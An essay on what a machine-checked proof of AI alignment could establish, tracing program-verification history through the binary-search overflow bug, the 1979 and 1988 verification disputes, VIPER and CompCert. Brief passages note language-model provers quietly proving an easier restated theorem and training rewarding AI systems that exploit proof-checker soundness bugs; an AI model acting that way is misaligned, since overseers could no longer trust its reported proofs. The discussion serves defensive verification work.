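# What a mathematical proof of alignment could and could not guarantee

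## What a formal proof about a system says

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want, or should want. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a system is aligned, and a few think proof is the only way to get AI that people can control. Suppose a computer checked every step of a proof about an advanced AI system, and the proof ended with the line "this system is aligned". What would people know, and what would they still have to believe on other grounds?

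A machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that verifies software, the checker cannot determine whether the definitions fit the real code or whether the theorem is the one anybody wanted. Such a proof establishes less than people ordinarily mean by "proof", but it still establishes a great deal. A seven-line program is enough to show both what it establishes and what it leaves open.

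### The parts of a proof about a system

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms and definitions in which a machine can check every step. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, three systems for writing formal proofs, each have a proof checker at their core. The checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so people can rely on proofs too long for anyone to read, such as some that AI systems wrote in 2026.

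A proof can only be about a mathematical object, not a physical computer, so the engineer first writes a system model, a mathematical description of the program, network or machine. If the system acts on its surroundings, the engineer also needs a world model that describes them. The engineer then writes the specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. The theorem is that everything the system can do, according to the models, meets the specification.

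Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. A proof is a form of verification. *The Proof*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's account of its work on the operating-system kernel seL4, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The Lean reference manual likewise distinguishes having a valid proof of a theorem from knowing what the theorem means.

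A theorem is called vacuous if nothing satisfies its assumptions. Such a theorem is true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into formal language. The testers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so a checker will accept a proof of the theorem even though the original step is wrong.

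Every proof about a real system depends on some things that it does not prove, which together are called the trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of how to disclose one. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as it does in the formal model. It also includes an assumption that the developers know to be false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can travel, but the model omits timing, so an attacker may learn something from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still true, but it covers only leaks through the channels in the model.

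### The form of a correctness theorem

Many theorems about programs have a common shape. Let Q be the program. Let P be the precondition, a statement about the situation before Q starts, and let R be the postcondition, a statement about the situation after Q finishes. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, writes the theorem as

P {Q} R

and reads it as: if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q is complete. Spelled out, for every starting state s and every final state t, if P holds in s, and Q started in s stops in t, then R holds in t.

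A program that runs forever has no final state, so it satisfies P {Q} R for any P and R. Hoare points out that the notation describes the results "provided that the program successfully terminates". Guaranteeing that the program gives an answer, and not just that it never gives a wrong one, requires a second theorem showing that it stops.

### Binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Programmers often get it wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that when Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers, roughly 90% still had bugs in their code after thirty minutes of testing and fixing.

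Take an array a with n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a value to look for, the key. The program is this:

```
low = 0;  high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:        low  = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:   high = mid - 1
    else:                   return mid
return "not found"
```

The precondition is that the array is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the program has returned either a position that holds the key, or "not found" if the key is not in the array.

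The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop begins and that each pass through the loop preserves. For this program, the invariant is that every entry to the left of low is smaller than the key and every entry to the right of high is larger.

At the start, there are no entries to the left of position 0 or to the right of position n − 1, so the invariant holds. The loop runs only while low ≤ high, and the average of two integers, rounded down, lies between them, so low ≤ mid ≤ high and mid is a real position in the array. If the entry at mid is smaller than the key, so is every entry before it, because the array is in order, and moving low to mid + 1 keeps the invariant true. If the entry is larger than the key, so is every entry after it, and moving high to mid − 1 keeps the invariant true. Otherwise the entry equals the key, and the program returns a correct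 position.

Suppose instead that the loop ends without returning a position. Then low has passed high, so every position in the array lies to the left of low or to the right of high. The invariant implies that no entry equals the key, so "not found" is correct. The loop must end because the number of positions left to search, high − low + 1, cannot fall below zero, and each pass that does not return an answer lowers it by at least one.

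Meyer, in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, compares this kind of argument to mathematical induction, with the start of the loop as the base case and each pass as the inductive step. Because the argument works like induction, a few paragraphs of reasoning cover every sorted array of every length and every possible key, which is an infinite number of cases.

A Java int occupies 32 bits and can hold at most 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that limit, Java reports no error and the result wraps around to the negative numbers, which amounts to subtracting 2^32. If a program searches part of a very large array, from low = 1,200,000,000 to high = 1,300,000,000, the midpoint should be 1,250,000,000. But the sum of the two ends is 2,500,000,000, which does not fit, so the machine stores −1,794,967,296 instead. Half of that is −897,483,648, which is not a valid position because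 array positions cannot be negative.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this fault had been in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library for about nine years. It was also in the version that Bentley had proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. The fault can occur when searching a whole array of at least 2^30 (roughly a billion) entries.

One of the bug reports, OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), includes a short program that triggers the failure. It creates an array of 1.1 billion bytes, all 0 except the last, which is 1, and searches for the 1. The first five midpoints are correct, and each moves low closer to the end. On the sixth pass, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999. Their sum exceeds the limit by about 18 million and wraps to −2,129,342,297. Halving that and rounding down gives −1,064,671,149, the position in the error message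 quoted in the report.

The proof stops matching the machine at the step that assumes the average of two integers lies between them. This always holds for mathematical integers but can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where there is a largest integer and a sum can exceed it. The derivation contains no mistake, and the theorem is still true of its system model, which has no largest integer.

In Java the search now stops with an error, while in C it reads whatever lies outside the array, with unpredictable results. Read strictly, Hoare's conditional theorem still holds in the Java case, because a search that crashes never completes and so never completes with a wrong answer. But the theorem that the search always reaches an answer no longer holds.

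The people who wrote such proofs knew about the gap. Hoare's paper describes several kinds of arithmetic, using a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. On that machine, 2 + 3 might have no result, so that the program halts; it might be 3, the largest number available; or it might wrap around to 1. Hoare adds that a result proved for one kind of arithmetic may not hold on a machine that uses another. Bentley had also left the point open. In the original article, which Meyer quotes, he called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would show that the program was free of word overflow.

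The fix is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2. This gives the same number over the integers, and no intermediate result on the machine exceeds high. Bloch also offered a fix for C, which later had to be corrected. Its first version added the two numbers and then dealt with the overflow, but the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the fix relied on a wrong model of the programming language.

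A verifier easily finds the fault once someone writes the limit into the model. Dasdan wrote binary search in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and added by hand the requirement that low + high stay within 32 bits. Dafny rejected the old midpoint line and accepted the repaired program. *Overflow Checking*, from the documentation for Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, shows how much the verdict depends on such choices. By default, Gobra ignores overflow. With the check switched on, it rejects the old midpoint line for an array of 2^63 − 1 entries and accepts the repaired one. For an array of 2^31 entries, one more than the largest 32-bit integer, Gobra accepts the program when integers have 64 bits but reports an error for the same program text when they have 32.

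### Five conditions

For a proof about a system to protect anyone, five things have to hold:

1. The derivation is valid.
2. The system model fits the system.
3. The world model fits the world.
4. The specification expresses what people want.
5. All this stays true as the system changes.

The midpoint bug broke only the second condition, but the others can easily fail for the same seven lines. The proof assumes that the array is sorted and stays sorted during the search. If another program inserts an entry halfway through, the surroundings no longer match their description, and the third condition fails. The fourth can fail when the key occurs several times in the array. Any of its positions satisfies the postcondition, but someone looking up a customer's earliest order needs the first. Dasdan treats finding the first occurrence as a separate variant of the algorithm, with its own specification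 and proof.

The fifth condition is the easiest to forget. Dasdan notes that Python's standard library still computes the midpoint by adding the two ends, which is correct because Python's integers can grow as large as memory allows. A programmer who copies the line into C or Java, where the sum can overflow, introduces a bug and may trust the line because it was correct in Python. The bug can also surface when the program hasn't changed. Bloch remarks that an array of a billion elements was inconceivable when *Programming Pearls* appeared, so the mismatch between model and machine did no harm until memory became cheap.

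That leaves the first condition, which machines can check best, though some trust is still required. The Lean manual describes a strict procedure for proofs that may come from a dishonest source. It includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category and lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for the procedure. Several independently written checkers examine the proof, and software outside the prover's control compares the theorem with the one originally posed. The user still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that nobody misread the original statement. The first two are small worries by engineering standards. The seL4 developers advise people worried about the seL4 proof to look at its assumptions about the machine, which they think are much more likely to cause problems than an error in the checker.

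Proof can also establish some of the other conditions. Hoare suggested that engineers could prove the compiler and the hardware circuits correct too, so that confidence in the result would depend only on the reliability of the electronics. The seL4 team has done part of this. On several types of processor, they verify the translated machine code, so they no longer need to trust the compiler, the program that produced it. Each step replaces an assumption with a theorem that has smaller assumptions of its own. The assumptions that remain at the end are about the physical world, and people have to check them by other means.

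### Proof compared with testing

The usual alternative to proving a program correct is to run it on examples. In the manuscript *EWD268*, Edsger Dijkstra objected that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample. Meyer points out that even a simple program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

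A failed test, however, proves that the program is incorrect, as Meyer points out. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes a proof as a claim about all cases and a test as a claim that some case exists. Keles concludes that, in practice, another person can read, understand and reproduce a bug report, but to check a claim of verification they must first examine the definitions and the model, and a mistake in any of these can invalidate the claim.

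A proof covers every case in its model, which testing cannot do. It will find a fault that only a one-in-a-trillion input triggers, provided the model includes that input and its consequences. A test covers very few cases, but it runs on the actual machine, with the actual integers, and includes whatever the model leaves out. Bloch concluded from the midpoint bug that a program must be tested as well as proved correct. He was right, but Bentley had done both and still missed the bug. His tests missed it because nobody in the 1980s ran them on a billion elements, and his proof missed it because its integers had no limit. Testing with a much larger array or adding one more line to the model could have caught it.

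Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which thing were verified, and list what the proof assumes. A full claim has the form "system Y has property X under assumptions Z". Nobody can yet assess "a proof that this AI is aligned", because it specifies a system but doesn't define "aligned" or state any assumptions. The claim about the textbook program can be written out in full. The property is that the search ends, either at a position that holds the key or with a correct "not found". The system is the seven lines above. The assumptions are that the array is in order, that nothing alters it during the search, and that integers have no upper limit. A programmer with a billion-element array would have seen that the last assumption didn't hold.

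## The early dispute over proving programs correct

Anyone can read the binary search proof in a few minutes and check every line, but nobody can do that with a proof about an operating system. In the 1970s, when computer scientists began to hope for proofs about whole working systems, three critics asked why anyone should believe a proof too long and too dull to read. In 1988 a philosopher questioned instead whether people can learn anything certain about a running machine from a theorem.

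The practice they attacked dates to the 1940s. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct using a technique that Robert Floyd later made into a general method. The method attaches assertions to points in the program and shows that each one holds whenever execution reaches that point. The loop invariant for binary search is one such assertion.

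### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) start from the premise that program verification is meant to make people more confident that software works. They argue that whether a proof can do this depends on how proofs make people confident of anything, and that mathematics is the place to find out.

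De Millo and colleagues start from the premise that a written proof does little by itself to establish that a theorem is true. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year. Other mathematicians ignore most of these and later reject some of the rest. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

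On this account, people come to believe a theorem through what happens after the proof is written down. In a 1977 conference paper with the same title, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis listed the stages. Mathematicians read the proof, and journals referee, publish and review it. People discuss it, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Paul Cohen's technique of forcing went through most of these stages. When he announced his results in set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed the proofs. Others then gave the technique an algebraic form and found new uses for it, and by 1976 graduate students were routinely learning it.

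The second premise is that program proofs cannot enter this process. The proof of even a small program can run to dozens of pages of routine substitutions, and because it concerns only that program, nobody else has a reason to read it, let alone generalise it. Mathematicians rush to tell colleagues about a new proof, but someone who did the same with a program verification would soon become "a social pariah". People can therefore believe such a proof only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all", so verification fails at its purpose.

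De Millo and colleagues expected someone to propose that a computer read the proofs instead. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They were sure this would never happen, but said that even if it did, the programmer would still not know the limits within which the program works, or what it does beyond them. They thought the message might even do harm. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected verified programs to have none. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic and argued that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse its failure will be.

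Two more of their objections would apply even if people did read the proof. The first is that working programs change all the time, and the critics saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a version that differed by one line. The second is that a program is formal but its requirements start out as somebody's informal wishes, so at some point a person has to turn those wishes into something formal, and no proof covers that step. The payroll program of the French National Railroad, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for travelling uphill and one for downhill. Few people could look at a formal statement of such rules and see whether it was right.

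### The replies of 1979

According to an account of a later debate on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the paper reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Many of the letters in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, published that November, expressed delight, but two did not.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that he did not think the matter should be "decided by a general election". He compared programmers who only test their programs with geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. Floyd and others had shown that a program is a mathematical object, so people can reason about it as they reason about triangles. A program without an argument for its correctness therefore has the same standing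 as a conjecture. Lamport also noticed that the journal's rules for publishing programs, printed in the same issue as the critics' paper, covered indentation, comments and dialects of Fortran but did not require any demonstration that the program was correct.

Lamport and his opponents were partly talking about different things. De Millo and colleagues had written about whether people have good reason to believe that a conclusion follows from axioms, which is a separate question from whether it does follow. The past errors they describe show that mathematicians are unreliable judges of long proofs, which is a reason to want a more reliable way to check them.

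W. D. Maurer of George Washington University compared program verifiers to compilers. Programmers once translated their programs into machine language by hand, until compilers took over the work. Maurer wrote that nobody reads a compiler's output because people trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also answered the complaint that strict formal proof is impractical by estimating how long a computer would take to check *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived parts of mathematics from logic. The work has 1,907 pages. At 35 lines a page and 100,000 computer instructions to check each line, a machine that performs a million instructions a second would finish in under two hours.

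Maurer also denied that verification bores everyone. A colleague of his could not show that a certain program for sorting 100 numbers ever stops. The program swaps neighbouring entries that are out of order, and its position in the list, I, wanders up and down until it reaches 100. As with binary search, the proof that it stops needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw how to find one, and he turned back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The number they needed is

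2U − I + 99

If the program makes no swap, I goes up by one and the total falls by one. If it makes a swap, U falls by one, which lowers the total by two. I then usually moves back by one, so the total falls by one overall. At the start of the list, I moves forward by one instead, so the total falls by three. Since I is at most 99 while the loop runs, the total is never negative, so the program must stop.

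The three critics answered that this proved their point. Maurer had turned back because the program was eleven lines long and interesting, and they doubted he would do so for a report-writing program buried in an accounting package. They added that nobody had objective evidence that verification was as effective as ordinary testing, only testimony from the verifiers.

That complaint was fair in 1979, but evidence has come in since. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, mentions a study of C compilers in which the only bugs found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in parts the proof doesn't cover.

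Maurer had the stronger argument about changes to programs. If a programmer carefully changes one subroutine, the others keep their preconditions and postconditions, and most of the old proof still stands. But proofs were expensive: Maurer said he could prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and agreed that this was not worth the money. If an AI system can write the new proof after each change, much of that expense also goes away.

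He fully conceded that no proof can show that a specification is what the users wanted. He expected a verified program to still contain faults, such as sending out a cheque for $0.00, because the specification did not rule them out.

### Proofs as messages and proofs as certificates

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) revisited the paper in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, with much better tools available. They agreed with De Millo and colleagues that proving is a social activity but denied that formal proof works against this. In their account, a proof both explains to people why a statement is true and certifies that it is. Mathematicians had always used one text for both purposes, but with a proof checker they can leave the certification to the machine and write the explanation themselves for each other.

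By then, some proofs in mathematics itself had become too large for people to check fully. Thomas Hales had used extensive computer calculation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years of work, the referees reported that they believed the proof but could not check all of it. Hales responded by starting a project to produce a formal proof. Asperti and colleagues list other theorems, including the four-colour theorem, that already had formal proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines.

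The length of a proof from first principles, which had impressed the critics, matters less than it seems, because a checker doesn't need to expand every lemma into axioms. It checks the lemma once and then relies on the statement. Formal proofs can therefore build on a shared library, which people write together, correct and reuse. The 1977 conference paper expressed a similar hope for programming, that general components would become more believable as more people used them.

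Formalizing mathematics still took a lot of work in 2009. Asperti and colleagues cite estimates of a week for each page of a textbook and 140 person-years for the standard undergraduate curriculum. They also thought it would be a mistake to admit only checked proofs, because wrong proofs can be useful. Without Per Martin-Löf's mistaken proof about one logical system, they say, computer science would probably not have Jean-Yves Girard's System F, an important theory of types.

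Richard Lipton, one of the original three, looked back with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), where he emphasizes explanation. He contrasts Hales with Maryna Viazovska, who solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Other mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four colleagues had adapted it to 24 dimensions. Lipton thinks a great proof lets people prove something new, and that a formal check does not help them do this.

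He is describing what mathematicians want from a proof. Airline passengers want the control software to work, and a certificate that nobody understands would serve them well if it were sound and proved the right property. An explanation of why the software is safe would still help engineers tell which changes would make it unsafe. Lipton's other question, "Who proves that the specification is correct?", applies to both passengers and mathematicians.

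### What a checker cannot read for people

AI systems can now write millions of lines of formal proof, far more than anyone will ever read. De Millo and colleagues held that believing a proof requires reading it, which would mean that nobody should believe any of these proofs. But they conflated checking a derivation with reading the theorem it proves. A proof checker checks derivations better than a person does, though somebody still has to read the theorem and every definition it uses and decide whether they mean what they should.

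The social process in mathematics had also been doing that job, as one of the critics' examples shows. Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. De Millo and colleagues, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, note that mathematicians repeatedly reformulated this statement for almost two hundred years. They had to, because it fails for some objects that people would call solids, such as a picture frame, which has a hole through it. A checker in Euler's day could have confirmed that each step of a proof followed from the definition of a solid, but it could not have detected that the definition left out picture frames.

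Mathematicians tend to discover bad definitions by using and generalising them, so the definitions in a large shared library of mathematics have been well tested, while the specification of a single system has been tested very little. De Millo and colleagues observed that specifications for algorithms can stay the same for decades, while those for working systems are long and peculiar and change from day to day. This part of their argument still holds now that proof checkers exist. A formal definition of "aligned" would certainly attract more critics than the specification of a railway's payroll program, but it would be new, and engineers would not have years of experience relying on it.

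AI provers are another reason to read the statement that was proved. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned a system safety mailing list that language models sometimes rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Trusting a checker instead of a reader also means assuming that the checker works. A checker has a soundness bug if it can accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. One such bug can make every result worthless, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who can get the checker to accept a proof of a contradiction can then prove that any program is correct.

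This happened to Lean in July 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the file, which had none of the placeholders that users put in for unfinished steps. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a fault in how the kernel, the small core program that does the checking, handled certain data types defined in terms of themselves. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix an hour later.

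A second case is *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits. It presents a very short Lean "proof" of a theorem that took more than 350 years to prove, and it does so without needing a fault in the kernel. The "proof" uses a command called native_decide, which runs a calculation as compiled code and adds an axiom saying that the answer is right. The compiler, a much bigger program than the kernel, must then also be trusted. Anyone who asks Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem will see the extra one, whereas a fault in the kernel might leave no such trace.

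The usual remedy is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, as in the Lean manual's strict procedure. Trail of Bits wants more work on independent kernels, including lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean.

Matthias Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether stronger guarantees of soundness would make a practical difference. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

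Paulson's experience was with people, who seldom run into such bugs and gain nothing from them. A training process that rewards an AI system for accepted proofs will reward it just as much for exploiting a bug in the checker. The two false proofs of 2026 were also easy to suspect, because every mathematician would have heard of a real counterexample to the Collatz conjecture or a real one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A false lemma in the middle of a proof about a control program would surprise nobody. This is a good reason to recheck AI-written proofs routinely, but it does not overturn Paulson's ranking, since rechecking a proof takes much less effort than finding out that a model is unrealistic.

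### Fetzer's objection

*Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) argued that a theorem would not guarantee anything about the machine, even if its derivation were valid and several checkers agreed. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, thought that advocates of verification were using the word "program" both for an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about, and for something that runs on a computer and causes physical events. He concluded that guaranteeing by proof how a running program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

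Three of his critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, boiled the argument down to three steps:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines do execute.
3. Trying to guarantee the reliability of programs when no guarantee is available gains little and may do a lot of harm.

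Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first step was understood as his opponents' view. The second step depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. A proof can give certainty about abstract things because knowledge of them does not depend on observation. But people learn how a computer behaves from experience, as they do with a bridge, and experience never gives certainty.

Fetzer's objection has little to do with the 1979 argument, as he said himself. He thought De Millo and colleagues had mistaken the sketches in mathematics journals for real proofs. His objection would be just as strong if every verification were short, readable and well known.

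In *Editorial Process Verification*, a set of letters in the March 1989 Communications of the ACM, ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and attacked the editors for printing it. Their main complaint was that no serious researcher made the claim Fetzer was attacking, that a proof gives an absolute guarantee about hardware. They pointed to work on verified compilers, operating systems and processors, and warned that his reasoning would also condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer, who called them "The Gang of Ten", replied that the examples did not help because compilers and processors are physical things too. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, stood by the decision to publish, noting that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

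The dispute over whether anyone had claimed an absolute guarantee was partly about a sentence in Tony Hoare's 1969 paper. It calls programming an exact science because all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer and others quoted it against the verifiers. Hoare had written of the consequences of running a program "in any given environment", and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, later pointed out that some of the quotations omitted that phrase.

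### Barwise's diagnosis

The logician Jon Barwise made the most useful contribution in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 account of the dispute for mathematicians. He noticed that Fetzer's opponents had made concessions without saying so. Nobody was defending a mathematical guarantee about a physical object. Bevier, Smith and Young defended verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions, and argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal had asked to put the dispute in perspective, said that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

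Barwise thought they need not have retreated so far, because the same problem arises wherever people apply mathematics. An astronomer proves a theorem about a model of the solar system, and the theorem is true of the planets to the extent that the model fits them. A verifier likewise proves a theorem about a model of a computer. People get confused when they forget that the model and the thing are different, a mistake Barwise named the Fallacy of Identification. Mathematicians make it all the time while they work, and it does no harm until they have finished the proof and want to say something about the world.

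On this view, Fetzer's second step is correct but no cause for alarm, since it applies equally to bridges, and his third step does not follow from it. Engineers built computers and understand them well, so models of computers are better than most models in science. A sound proof is therefore good evidence about the machine, though it does not provide certainty.

Fetzer ended up close to this position. In a later exchange he insisted that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The dispute was reduced to a demand that people not claim more than applied mathematics can deliver.

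Paulson has less patience with Fetzer. He points out that Einstein's equation E = mc² is also a theorem in a mathematical theory, and it has had dramatic effects on the physical world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that a proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team does not believe that. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they still test, among other things, the code that the proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, how it works with other software, and whether the interface does what its users expect.

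Paulson also shares Dijkstra's view that testing alone is not enough. After driving a car for half an hour, a driver can guess how it will manage a steep hill. Software doesn't allow that kind of guess, because a program that runs well can still fail under a very specific condition, like a car that might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Barwise's main worry was that even a perfect fit between the model and the computer would show only that the machine carries out the intended algorithm. People want to know whether the algorithm does the intended job in the machine's actual surroundings, with its actual users. Answering that takes a model of the surroundings and the users, including what the users believe and want. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He thought that many of the faults in widely used programs came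 from situations and users that the designers had not foreseen. Critics now make the same argument against plans for provably safe AI.

### The model and the rising moon

Barwise credited this concern to Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher who had published *The Limits of Correctness* in 1985. The paper opens with an incident from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat had reasons to doubt it. The system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The officers did not recommend a counter-attack. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not considered.

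According to this argument, people building a computer system first model the problem, then write the program in the model's terms. The model leaves out almost everything, because otherwise no one could get anything done. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in the same terms. The finished system, however, acts in the world, which includes everything the model left out. A proof can therefore establish that the program agrees with the model, but not whether the model agrees with the world.

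Proving that the software at Thule met its specification might not have been difficult. If the specification treated strong echoes from above the horizon as missiles, a program that reported missiles at moonrise was correct. Fetzer's objection would not have helped find the fault, because the computer may have worked exactly as its designers expected. Of the five conditions, Fetzer was asking whether the system model fits the system, and Cantwell Smith was asking whether the world model fits the world.

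Cantwell Smith also asked whether people could sleep more easily if someone proved all such systems correct, and answered no. Peter Ladkin, who quotes this, finds the conclusion drastic and takes it to mean that designing a system from a model rules out rigorous verification altogether. That claim would be too strong, because once somebody has thought of the moon, they can add it to the model. A verifier will then reject a program that mistakes the moon for missiles, just as Dafny rejected the old midpoint line after Dasdan wrote in the 32-bit limit. It is hard to dispute the narrower claim that somebody has to think of the moon first and that no proof will prompt them to do so.

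### VIPER

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people. The designers kept it simple so that they could reason about it, and the chip went on sale with the claim that its design had been proven correct.

What people had proved depended on the level of description. At the top, a specification gave the effect of each instruction on the processor's memory and registers. The second level broke each instruction into the main stages the processor goes through. The third, the block model, set out the components and their connections. The fourth described the logic gates, and the manufacturers made the chip from that description.

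Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, used the proof checker HOL to prove that the second description agreed with the first. She then took on the block model, which was much harder, and completed only part of the proof. Between the block model and the gates, the laboratory relied on simulation and other checks that were not formal proofs. The chips themselves were physical objects, which engineers could only test.

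Cohn made this point first in her 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, where she warns that the word "proof" misleads people who do not know what it covers. A proof in this field relates one description of a device to another. It cannot cover the device itself or its designers' intentions, because neither is a formal object. Paulson, her colleague at Cambridge, recommends her criticism over Fetzer's because it avoids philosophy and targets claims that exaggerate how much has been verified. Fetzer also praised the paper, and was surprised that Cohn was among the critics who rejected his analysis.

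Charter Technologies, a small British company, had bought a licence to market VIPER. In 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the claims of mathematical proof had misrepresented the chip. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation that year before the trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. An advertisement in the form Keles recommends would have said that the description of the processor's main stages agrees with the top-level specification, that part of the block model does too, and that the rest had been simulated and tested.

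## What went wrong in systems that had been proved correct

VIPER went on sale with its proof only partly done, so its history is weak evidence of how well a finished proof holds up. Better evidence came later, when researchers completed proofs about a compiler, several distributed systems and an operating-system kernel, and other researchers tried hard to find faults in these systems. Almost every fault they found was in code that the proof did not cover or in an assumption that it relied on. In 2026 AI systems wrote much longer proofs about software already in everyday use, and those proofs have similar limits.

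### A compiler under random testing

A bug in a compiler can break a program that has nothing wrong with it, and the programmer will usually look for the fault in the wrong place. CompCert, developed mainly by Xavier Leroy at the French research institute Inria, compiles most of the C language and comes with a proof written in Rocq. Its theorem concerns a source program S and the compiled program T that CompCert produces from it. If S does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, then

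behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

where a behaviour is a possible sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether the program stops. In other words, the compiled program can do only what the source program allows. The theorem applies only when CompCert actually produces a program, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it too, just as a program that never stops satisfies Hoare's P {Q} R.

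The proof of the CompCert compiler assumes that the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language are accurate. In 2011 it also didn't cover the front end, which read the program text and worked out the type of each expression, or the ordinary assembler that turned CompCert's output into the final bytes.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the output. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler had probably made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler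 they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

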